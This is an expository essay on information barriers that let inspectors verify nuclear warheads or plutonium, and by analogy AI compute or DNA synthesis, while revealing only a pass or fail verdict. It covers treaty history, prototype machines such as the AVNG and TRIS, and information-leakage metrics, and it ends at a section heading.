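# Monitoring that reveals only violations: information barriers from nuclear warheads to AI, laboratories and DNA synthesis

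## The problem: proving compliance without showing secrets

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that takes in secret measurements and lets out only an agreed answer, usually "pass" or "fail". Arms-control scientists developed the idea for nuclear warheads, where an inspector needs to know that a warhead is genuine but the country that owns it will not show how it works. Researchers have since proposed similar arrangements for AI computing, laboratories and companies that make DNA to order. In each setting, someone wants assurance that no one is preparing a catastrophe, but the people under inspection are entitled to keep certain secrets, such as weapon designs, commercial processes or private conversations.

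### The inspection paradox

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, ask how anyone can confidently identify a warhead as authentic without the design information that proves it. The difficulty, called the inspection paradox, is that a measurement detailed enough to rule out a fake will usually also reveal something about the materials and shape inside.

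Treaties have mostly gone around it. New START, the 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia, verified the missiles and bombers that carry warheads and left the warheads themselves alone. An agreement to dismantle individual warheads could not take that route, because a country could hand over fakes, collect the credit and keep the real weapons. So the owner, called the host, has to convince the other party, the inspector, that each object is real. (Papers on AI and cryptography usually say "prover" and "verifier".)

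Vavrek and colleagues set three requirements for an ideal procedure. Completeness means that every genuine item passes, soundness means that every fake fails, and information security means that an honest host reveals nothing beyond the verdict.

Any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold. Completeness fails when a detector drifts out of calibration and a real warhead fails the test. The host then stands accused of cheating even though it kept its promise, and the obvious way to clear its name is to open the casing. Soundness fails when a dummy passes. A machine that passed every object would be complete and leak nothing, but it would be worthless because it could never detect a dummy. Information security fails when the inspector's screen shows the full radiation spectrum beside a correct verdict, because the spectrum reveals the warhead's design.

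In practice the first two are error rates, which the parties negotiate. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, write α for the chance that a valid item fails a test and β for the chance that a significantly different item passes, and leave the treaty to define "significantly". Repeating the test can make both overall error rates arbitrarily low, but it can also weaken information security, since each extra measurement could leak something. Completeness in this sense does not mean that the host has declared everything it owns. That is a separate property, called "no undeclared activity", and it is much harder to check.

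### The tradeoff between transparency and security

Warheads are an extreme case of a problem that affects many kinds of inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money, because inspectors with enough access to rule out secret cheating would also see things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain the lack of agreements, they argue, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they wanted. A 1951 CIA report that they cite noted that the more thorough the inspections, the less room the Soviet Union would have for concealment, but also "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

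Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that monitors it. Arming costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the monitoring side still notices the attempt with probability τ. The first state will keep a deal only if it has at least as much to lose by cheating as to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

On the left, S is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. The term in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and everyone can see the new weapons or because the monitor catches it first. On the right, W is the value of conflict to a state that has newly armed, V is what it gets when the other side punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The inequality sets a minimum value for τ, and Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

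Openness also has a ceiling. As τ rises, the monitoring state learns more that it could use in an attack, and past some level it gains more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. Monitoring can support an agreement only if the floor lies below this ceiling, in which case any amount between the two will work.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a stark example of this problem. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding those programmes and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons.

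### Three inspections or seven

In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the same tradeoff led to a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty against all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments asked for the right to send teams to a fixed number of suspicious sites each year. Each visit would settle whether a test had taken place, but it would also take foreigners across Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three inspections a year would be enough and any more would amount to spying, according to the Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the negotiating record.

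The Americans at first insisted on between twelve and twenty inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, gave the figure as eight to ten. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four, but Dean recalled making no such offer; the two sides had talked informally, without an interpreter. Kennedy said the Soviets could take any reasonable precaution against espionage on the journey, so long as the inspectors could satisfy themselves that they had reached the right place and could move freely within a limited area. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might come from beside a highly sensitive defence installation, and offered no solution except his belief that the two governments could work something out.

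By April 1963 the gap had narrowed to three inspections against seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter, which the Department of State (1963) cabled to Moscow, that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve". They did not resolve it, and on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three. Harriman reported the conversation to Washington in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. When the Americans assured him that the inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev replied that he would not trust a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping a man in the room, but Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where nobody thought inspections necessary,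 but did not ban underground tests.

Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither three nor seven came from a seismologist; each was a political judgment about how much remaining doubt a government should accept. That seems right, though the tradeoff may not explain the whole dispute. The two sides also disagreed about whether inspections were needed at all. Khrushchev had written in January that they were in general unnecessary and that he was offering a quota only for the sake of agreement, while American scientists maintained that they could not identify some events without a visit. Khrushchev was more willing to accept machines than people. At the same meeting where he refused even one inspection, he repeated his acceptance of "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. The Americans objected that the Soviets had offered too few of them and in the wrong places.

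Coe and Vaynman's model gives a reason to take that preference seriously. In the model, if monitoring exposes nothing of military use, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. An instrument that reveals only compliance could therefore allow agreements that would otherwise be impossible.

Their best historical example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on more limited inspections. American engineers devised a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles built there. Everyone understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations, and the United States judged the remaining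 risk acceptable.

A trusted third party could do the same job by looking at everything and announcing only whether the host complied. Coe and Vaynman doubt that states will often find one. The host has to believe that the other side has not infiltrated the monitor, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, and the inspecting state has to believe that the monitor would report a violation. Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that there are no false alarms. They say modest error would not change the results much, but the more often a compliant state faces punishment, the harder a deal is to sustain.

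### Three claims a monitor may have to support

"The host is complying" can mean several things, and an instrument that establishes one of them may have no bearing on the others. A monitor may have to support any of these claims:

1. This item is what the host declared it to be.
2. This item is not forbidden.
3. The host has left nothing undeclared.

From the Trilateral Initiative of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency onwards, engineers built warhead information barriers to check that an object is what its host says it is. The host presents the object and wants it to pass, so a cheating host must make something worthless look like a real warhead. The inspector can compare the object with agreed properties of a warhead or with a warhead already known to be genuine.

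The second claim reverses the incentives, because a violator now wants the banned item to look harmless. The sensor at the missile plant had an easy version of this job, since it only had to check for a short list of banned missiles with known dimensions. The job gets harder the more the banned item resembles ordinary goods. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which were easy to distinguish from civilian ships, but failed to limit air forces, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to restrict the military uses without losing the civilian ones. Monitoring for misuse of biology or AI faces a similar dilemma, since most of what passes through a DNA company or an AI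 service is legitimate, and some of that legitimate work looks much like the dangerous kind.

Measuring an item presented for inspection cannot establish the third claim. The test-ban inspections were meant to check that claim, since no government was going to declare an illegal explosion. So were the inspections in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue, against scholars who hold that no inspector could have proved the negative there, that enough inspectors in enough places could have satisfied the United States at a small fraction of the cost of the war. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, more or less did so. In their view, such inspections were impossible before the war because of what else the inspectors would have seen. If they are right, the tradeoff is most severe for the third claim, because the evidence for it is spread everywhere, along with the host's other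 secrets.

Monitoring for catastrophic misuse mainly needs the second and third claims. Daley's test case for AI is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computing, and the worst breach would be an undeclared run. Panda and James McKeon (2026) make a related complaint in *Trust, but P(verify)*, which is that writers on AI tend to conflate nuclear safeguards with the verification of an arms treaty between rivals. Through safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect in good time any diversion of nuclear material from a civilian programme. Panda and McKeon also think that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. A better instrument can therefore remove only some of the reasons for refusing an inspection.

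### Watching for a short list of acts

Bounded catastrophe surveillance is monitoring limited in advance to a short list of catastrophic acts and designed to reveal nothing else. The best-known argument for preventive surveillance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), would justify much broader monitoring. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery.

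Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves its present state, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something illegal, no body reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people among billions would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. If an act on that scale becomes easy enough, somebody will commit it, and punishing them afterwards would be too late to help anyone. A general defence would therefore have to detect preparations in time to stop them. Bostrom thinks this would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance, which in some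 scenarios would have to be running before the dangerous technology is invented.

He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He also describes less demanding, targeted measures that can give partial protection against a limited set of dangers. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA as a service, so that individuals would not buy their own synthesis machines. Bounded surveillance is a measure of this kind and has the same limit. It checks for dangers that somebody has already thought of and listed, so it may miss the black ball, which by definition nobody has discovered yet.

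Whether anyone can build monitoring that stays within such a list is partly a technical question. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for any system that enforces predetermined rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. Secret ballots have worked this way since antiquity. A bomb-sniffing dog does too, because it can show that a bag is safe without anyone learning what else is in it.

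Trask and colleagues trace most failures to three problems. The first is the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives information can usually reuse it. The second is bundling, which is that one fact often comes with others. A driver's licence that proves its holder is old enough to enter a bar also shows the doorman a name and address. The holder could cut out the date of birth and show only that, but no doorman would accept it. The inspection paradox is bundling with higher stakes. Appointing an overseer to look at everything and pass on only the relevant fact creates the third problem, recursive oversight, because someone must then watch the overseer.

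They think cryptography makes the second and third of these problems much easier to solve. A person can prove one attribute of a document without showing the document, and an auditor can run an agreed test on data without seeing it. They think the copy problem will never fully go away. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the framework to AI. Neither work settles which flows of information are good, and a system that enforces a list perfectly will do so even if the list is bad. Trask and colleagues call their tools morally agnostic and say that one must always ask for whom a flow is ideal.

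Any such design must therefore specify what it releases when nothing is wrong, what it releases when something is wrong, and whom each side has to trust.

Ideally, inspectors learn only that an object passed. In the system of Philippe and colleagues, a valid object produces a featureless pattern that the inspectors could have predicted before they arrived, so the pattern gives them no other information. Real designs often fall short of this ideal, sometimes in ways that aren't obvious. For example, Vavrek and colleagues point out that a list of the properties a warhead must have can itself be sensitive.

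Designers have tended to give less thought to what happens after an alarm. When a sniffer dog alerts to a bag, someone opens it. Similarly, when an object fails the test that Philippe and colleagues built, the result reveals some of its features, so secrecy is no longer guaranteed. They suggest that this could deter cheating, which is reasonable when the host is a government that chose to cheat. It is harder to justify when the host is one of millions of customers and the alarm was a mistake, because the test then exposes private information about someone who complied.

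An information barrier is an electronic overseer, so it too must be verified. A hidden function in its electronics could leak secrets to the inspector or falsely report an item as genuine to benefit the host. Vavrek and colleagues judge that proving that no such function exists is exceedingly difficult and may never be possible to everyone's satisfaction.

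## Information barriers: measuring attributes and showing only pass or fail

Many information barriers check attributes, which are measurable properties with agreed thresholds that an inspected item must meet. For example, the parties might agree that every container must hold more than two kilograms of plutonium. A machine measures the plutonium, compares the hidden result with the threshold and turns on a green or a red light. MacArthur argues in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that the measurement is classified but the threshold and the light are not, since the light shows only whether the item is consistent with the declaration. How much the light reveals about the measurement depends on where the parties set the threshold and how many times the inspector can request a measurement.

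### One container from start to finish

The AVNG, a machine for checking plutonium from weapons, is a good example. Experts from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had provisionally agreed on its specifications by 2001. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how it would work.

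When the operators switch the machine on, they calibrate the gamma-ray detector, measure the background radiation and check the neutron counter against a sample of californium-252, a strong neutron source. The host then places a sealed container in a shielded chamber. The inspector never sees inside the container. The computers need both gamma-ray and neutron data to calculate the mass, so the detectors record them at the same time to keep the period in which the computers hold secret data as short as possible. The operator can instruct the machine only through simple switches that select the type of measurement.

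Shielded cables carry the signals to a cabinet that blocks electromagnetic emissions and shows signs of tampering if anyone opens it. The computers inside have no hard drives. Their programs are stored in read-only memory, and the measurements are held in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The computers compare the results with the thresholds, and a one-way link carries the yes-or-no answers to the lights outside. If anyone breaks into the machine during a secret measurement, a separate device called the security watchdog cuts the power, erasing the data.

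An inspector who sees only lights has little reason to believe them, so the designers included an open mode in which the inspector can measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The only connection between the security devices and the measuring equipment is the power supply, so the equipment receives no signal that could make it behave differently in secure mode. This helps, but it cannot rule out a function hidden in the electronics.

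### What the detectors measure

Gamma rays are a high-energy form of light. Each radioactive isotope emits them at its own set of energies, so a detector that measures those energies can identify the isotopes in a container. The measurements form a spectrum, a graph with a peak at each characteristic energy. The relative sizes of the peaks show the ratio of one isotope to another. Plutonium for weapons is mostly plutonium-239 and has much less plutonium-240 than plutonium from power reactors.

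Gamma rays are a poor guide to mass, because plutonium is so dense that it absorbs most of the rays from its own interior. Neutrons escape more easily. Atoms of plutonium-240 occasionally split by themselves and release several neutrons at once. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive in these bursts, from which a computer can estimate the mass of plutonium-240. The gamma-ray spectrum gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. If the estimate were 200 grams and the ratio 0.1, the container would hold about two kilograms of plutonium-239.

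The same data can reveal much more than mass, because other materials in a warhead absorb some gamma rays and let others through, which changes the spectrum. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that British scientists who measured their country's warheads in the early 2000s concluded that someone might be able to work out design information from the raw data.

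### The Trilateral Initiative

The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. The two countries had more plutonium than their arsenals needed, and the initiative aimed to put some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring so that nobody could turn it back into weapons. Existing voluntary agreements let a government withdraw its material at any time. The IAEA's usual instruments would also have shown inspectors classified details. The two governments could not have shared these details even if they had wanted to, because Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

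The working group decided to let the IAEA accept classified pieces of plutonium without trying to establish that they came from warheads. Accepting only plutonium that the owner had already processed to remove its secrets would have been slow and expensive. Inspectors could have confirmed that an item came from a particular model of warhead, or started monitoring when the warhead came off its missile, but the group thought that both options would put too many secrets at risk.

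After reviewing the possible measurement methods, the group concluded that all of them could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. It therefore chose an information barrier with three attributes:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material.
- The mass of plutonium is above a minimum that the parties agree for each facility.

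The group never developed an equivalent for uranium.

American engineers showed a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. The following summer, outside the Initiative, they demonstrated another, which measured six attributes. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the Russian visitors chose a sample of plutonium oxide for a repeat measurement, and the Americans showed that the system would shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

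Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where the engineers could have diagnosed them. Langner and colleagues write that the teams spent a lot of time looking for the causes. In a real inspection, such a fault could make a compliant host fail, and nobody would know why. They suggested a private display that would show error codes to the host, but the inspector would need some assurance that the host was not using it to tamper with the machine. Calibration was also difficult. Inspectors normally test an instrument on samples of the material they intend to measure, after checking those samples independently. Here they could use only unclassified plutonium, which might be quite unlike the pieces being inspected.

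The group also drafted a model agreement that, with a few exceptions, barred a country from taking back material it had submitted. To decide how many stored items to check, the group assumed that the loss of about 1 per cent of the stock could signal a strategic change, although it never formally adopted the figure. In *Verification Is Possible*, Mayhew cites an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for the whole arrangement.

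In September 2002, after nearly 200 meetings, the head of the IAEA announced that experts from all three parties believed the technology could verify any form of fissile material without disclosing sensitive information. By then the American and Russian governments had decided to stop the work. They declared the study complete and never put its results into practice.

Mayhew mainly blames bad timing, since political interest ran out before the technical and legal work was finished, and adds that a feasibility study was easy to abandon. The parties also faced other problems, most of them unrelated to whether the lights would leak secrets. Cliff and colleagues report that the United States wanted both sides to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms. It planned to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, but Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first.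 Russia's representative at the IAEA failed to get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement, and a separate deal on plutonium in 2000 drew attention away. The group had not settled how inspectors would make sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, or what would happen to the remaining items if one of them failed.

American and Russian scientists carried on without the IAEA. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, built an AVNG with thresholds of two kilograms for mass and 0.1 for the isotope ratio, and showed it to a joint audience in June 2009, according to *AVNG system objectives and concept*. *AVNG system demonstration* describes how the presenters ran it in both modes on several plutonium sources of a few kilograms each. Mayhew writes that the tests satisfied Russian security officials and provided a proof of concept, though the IAEA would still have to authenticate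 the machine before relying on it.

### Smaller machines

The AVNG was a large box with two kinds of detector. In 1999 Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a portable alternative called TRADS, the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System, which ran on batteries and had a single gamma-ray detector. Sandia designed it to measure complete weapons as well as components, and tested it at Pantex, the plant where the United States dismantles its warheads. One processor analysed the secret spectrum, while another ran the keypad and a display that could show only "yes", "no" or "failure".

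In *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, Seager (2007) reports that one detector was enough to confirm the mass and the isotope ratio with high confidence. But the method estimated only a minimum mass, and Seager warns that the parties might have to set the threshold considerably below the actual mass. A low threshold keeps genuine items from failing, but it also lets items with much less plutonium pass. Sandia's next machine, TRIS, compared each item with a stored template.

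Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together in 2007, partly to learn how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament. In a paper for the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported that each had built a prototype from the joint design, using a germanium detector and ordinary commercial electronics. The machine showed a green light if the container held the declared material and a red light if the material was absent or there was too little of it, then deleted all the data.

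Britain and Norway tested both prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing a fictional nuclear-armed country called Torland and Britain supplying the inspectors. To avoid spreading knowledge of weapons, they put a cobalt-60 source in the mock bomb instead of plutonium. Both machines worked, which was good evidence that a nuclear-armed country and a non-nuclear one could design and operate a barrier together. However, recognising a known cobalt source is much easier than measuring plutonium inside a weapon.

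### What attributes give away and what they miss

As Vavrek and colleagues warned, the list of attributes can itself be sensitive. If a treaty required every item to have a mass between 4.9 and 5.1 units, anyone who read the treaty would know the mass almost exactly. The usual solution is to set loose thresholds. The Trilateral attributes include a minimum mass but no maximum, and the limit of 0.1 separates weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium without revealing the exact composition of either.

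Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that a narrow range of acceptable values may reveal more than the inspector needs to know, while a wide one makes the system easier to fool. For example, any object with enough weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three Trilateral tests, even if it had never been part of a warhead.

This hardly mattered for the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to take plutonium out of military use. A country that submitted an ordinary lump of weapons-grade plutonium would still have given up that plutonium. Under a treaty limiting the number of warheads, the same substitution would be cheating.

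Negotiators could add more attributes to make substitution harder. The American prototype with six attributes showed that a barrier can handle that many, but the host must be willing to have each additional property of the weapon tested. Negotiators could also rely on evidence from outside the machine. A 1996–97 study by the US Department of Energy, summarised by Cliff and colleagues, concluded that it is very difficult to determine whether an item is a genuine warhead. Inspectors might have to track it from a military base and then compare its radiation with that of its components after dismantlement.

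The measurements themselves can also be wrong. To calculate a mass from radiation outside a container, an analyst has to make assumptions about what lies between the plutonium and the detector, which is part of what the host wants to hide. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) therefore assesses how well each technique works on an item whose configuration the inspector does not fully know. Wrong assumptions could make a genuine item fail or a false one pass, and the inspector cannot look at the spectrum to check the result.

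### How much a light can reveal

Information theory measures how much an inspector can learn from the lights in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. On average, a pass-or-fail result can carry at most one bit, and it carries less if the inspector could already guess the answer. If the inspector was 99 per cent sure that an item would pass, the result carries about 0.08 bits on average. Three lights can carry at most three bits, but an honest host's container will normally show the three green lights that everyone expected.

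A few answers can still reveal a great deal if the inspector chooses the thresholds. Suppose a secret quantity lies between 0 and 1,024. The inspector first asks whether it is more than 512. If the answer is yes, the next threshold is 768, and if it is no, 256. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow the value to a range one unit wide, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Twenty answers would narrow it to about a millionth of the original range.

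The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds before the inspection, and they should also fix the number of tests. Detectors give slightly different readings in each test of the same item, so an item close to the threshold will sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and the proportion of passes shows roughly how close it is. An item far above the threshold will pass almost every time, which is another reason to set the threshold well below the true value.

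Counting bits does not show which secrets the bits are about. A single bit could be harmless, or it could be the one fact that the host most wants to protect. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, a 2020 paper from Sandia, propose a measure of how much a barrier leaks about a particular secret. Let X be the secret and Y what the inspector sees. A perfect barrier would satisfy

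p(X | Y) = p(X)

This means that seeing Y does not change the probability the inspector assigns to any possible value of X. That is the definition of statistical independence, so it holds only if the light is unrelated to the secret. This is hard to achieve, because a light that gives evidence about a weapon will usually be related to other facts about the weapon.

To measure how far a barrier falls short, they use a standard quantity called mutual information:

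I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over every combination of secret and signal and gives the average number of bits that the inspector learns about X by seeing Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent. It also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the host cannot know, so Reinhardt and colleagues calculate it for every possible set of prior beliefs and take the largest value, I*. The host and the inspector could calculate I* together, since they need only a model of the test and the detector's performance on objects that are not secret.

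They tried the measure on a simulated treaty about ordinary radioactive sources. A genuine item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wants to prove that the item is genuine without revealing which second isotope it contains, a secret of at most one bit. A detector counts gamma rays in one band of energies, and the machine displays "valid" if the count falls within an agreed range. The two genuine versions average about 1,510 and 1,450 counts per second. The container might also be empty or hold one of three fakes, which give between 1,020 and 1,750.

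With a fairly wide range, the display leaked nearly 0.8 bits about the extra isotope. Both genuine versions produce the same "valid" message, but this worst-case figure allows for inspectors who have learned something elsewhere. An inspector who already believes that the container holds either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium can infer from "valid" that it contains cobalt.

A much narrower range leaked very little about the isotope and still gave reasonable evidence that the item was genuine. Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that this design might be acceptable, but the range they recommend is so narrow that random variation in radioactive counts would make it reject at least three in ten genuine items on a one-second count. They also tested a barrier with a separate range for each genuine version, and it leaked a large amount about the isotope however wide they made the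 ranges. The figures depend on the detector, the items and the possible fakes, so they do not apply to warheads. But the example shows that MacArthur's assumption can fail, because comparing a secret measurement with a public threshold does not always produce a harmless answer.

### No treaty has used one on a warhead

Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the systems for checking warheads were somewhat mature but that no treaty had used one. American and Russian treaties counted warheads only indirectly, as Yan and Glaser (2015) note in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*. Inspectors under START and New START used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, as Reinhardt and colleagues point out.

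New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026), and nothing has replaced it. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that President Trump rejected a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and that the American government called for a new agreement that would include China.

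The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable. Kimball is unimpressed because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

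If serious negotiations begin, Mayhew and colleagues expect the next step to be counting, and perhaps limiting, the warheads themselves. Warheads are much smaller than missiles, so satellites would be less useful and inspectors would need closer access. That would give governments a reason to use information barriers, but they might start with something less intrusive. Some researchers have proposed tracking declared warheads with sensors and surveillance, without measuring what is inside them. Governments would probably accept this more readily because it puts fewer design secrets at risk, but it would not prove that the objects were warheads. A United Nations group of technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament should start work in 2027.

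## Templates: comparing an item with a trusted reference

A treaty that limits warheads needs a test that an ordinary lump of weapons-grade plutonium cannot pass. One option is to compare each item with a reference warhead that the host and the inspector both accept as genuine. A machine records the reference warhead's radiation signature behind an information barrier, and the two sides store this recording, called a template, under joint control. When the host later presents other items of the same type, the machine measures each one the same way, compares it with the template and displays only "match" or "no match".

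Templates are attractive because nobody has to write down what a warhead looks like. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) point out in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* that the precise values stay inside the template, hidden from the inspector. The comparison can therefore be much stricter than a check against any range of values that a host would agree to publish.

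### CIVET and the forgetful inspector

*CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) describes an imaginary, impartial expert who searches a vehicle for warheads, sends out one bit of information (contraband or no contraband) and then forgets the visit. Sastre, who worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, proposed replacing the expert with a computer that had no permanent memory. Every measurement would last the same time, because a machine that stopped when it had enough data would reveal how strongly the item was radiating.

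A machine that keeps no data from earlier measurements cannot compare today's item with last year's, so the version of CIVET that Brookhaven built in the early 1990s had a place for a template. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes four removable memory cards. The host controlled the card that held the template, but the machine could read it only with unscrambling data from a second card, which the inspector supplied. American teams used CIVET on warheads and their components in several exercises, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999).

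### How TRIS compares two spectra

TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, was based on an instrument that Pantex staff had used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in closed containers. Those staff were allowed to see the data. Sandia added an information barrier, much of it borrowed from TRADS, so that foreign inspectors could rely on the same kind of measurement without seeing the data.

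*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. TRIS detects gamma rays with a sodium iodide crystal, which blurs neighbouring peaks together and so gives less detail than CIVET's germanium detector. This is partly an advantage when the detail is secret. The operator puts a tungsten shield in front of the detector and measures the background. The machine then calibrates itself using two known peaks from a small amount of thorium that it carries. Next it measures the reference item, sorts the gamma rays into 17 broad energy groups and subtracts the background. The template consists of the 17 resulting numbers and the uncertainty in each.

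To protect the template from tampering, the machine adds a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only someone with a private key can produce. The machine makes the key by combining a random number from the host with one from the inspector, so neither side can work it out alone. The key is lost when the power goes off. The machine stores the signed template on a small memory chip that it can write to only once. If someone changed the template afterwards, the signature would no longer match.

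At a later inspection, the machine checks the signature, measures the declared item and calculates a statistic called the reduced chi-square. In its standard form this is

χ²ᵣ = (1/ν) Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the new reading in energy group i, tᵢ is the template's value for that group, σᵢ is the typical difference between two genuine items, and ν is the number of independent comparisons. If the differences are about as large as expected, the result is close to 1. TRIS reports a match if the result is below 4.

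The result depends heavily on σᵢ. Gamma rays arrive at random, so a group that averages 10,000 counts will typically vary by about 100, the square root of 10,000. Genuine warheads also differ slightly from each other, so the designers add an allowance. Seager lists an allowance of 1 per cent for the group around the main uranium-235 peak, but 30 per cent for a group that depends on uranium-232, whose concentration varies a lot. If the template has 10,000 counts in a group and a new item gives 9,000, the difference adds about 34 to the sum with a 1 per cent allowance, ignoring the background, but only about 0.1 with a 30 per cent allowance. The larger allowance prevents false alarms, but the group then contributes almost nothing to the test.

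The limit also has to suit the number of warheads. In *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* (1991), Fetter and Cochran point out that a test that wrongly rejected one genuine warhead in 100 would produce about ten false accusations for every 1,000 warheads dismantled. They expected the superpowers to dismantle between 10,000 and 50,000, and proposed a false-alarm rate of one in a million, which would keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole campaign between roughly 1 and 5 per cent. According to Fetter and Cochran's tables, a genuine item should exceed TRIS's limit of 4 less than once in a million tests if the allowances are right. Checking the allowances requires measurements of many warheads. In *Template Measurement Approach* (2014), Tewell, also of Sandia, says engineers still need a large population of like and unlike items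 before they can determine how tight the tolerance can be.

Sandia completed a second version of TRIS in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version that does the same job.

### Why a hash cannot do the comparison

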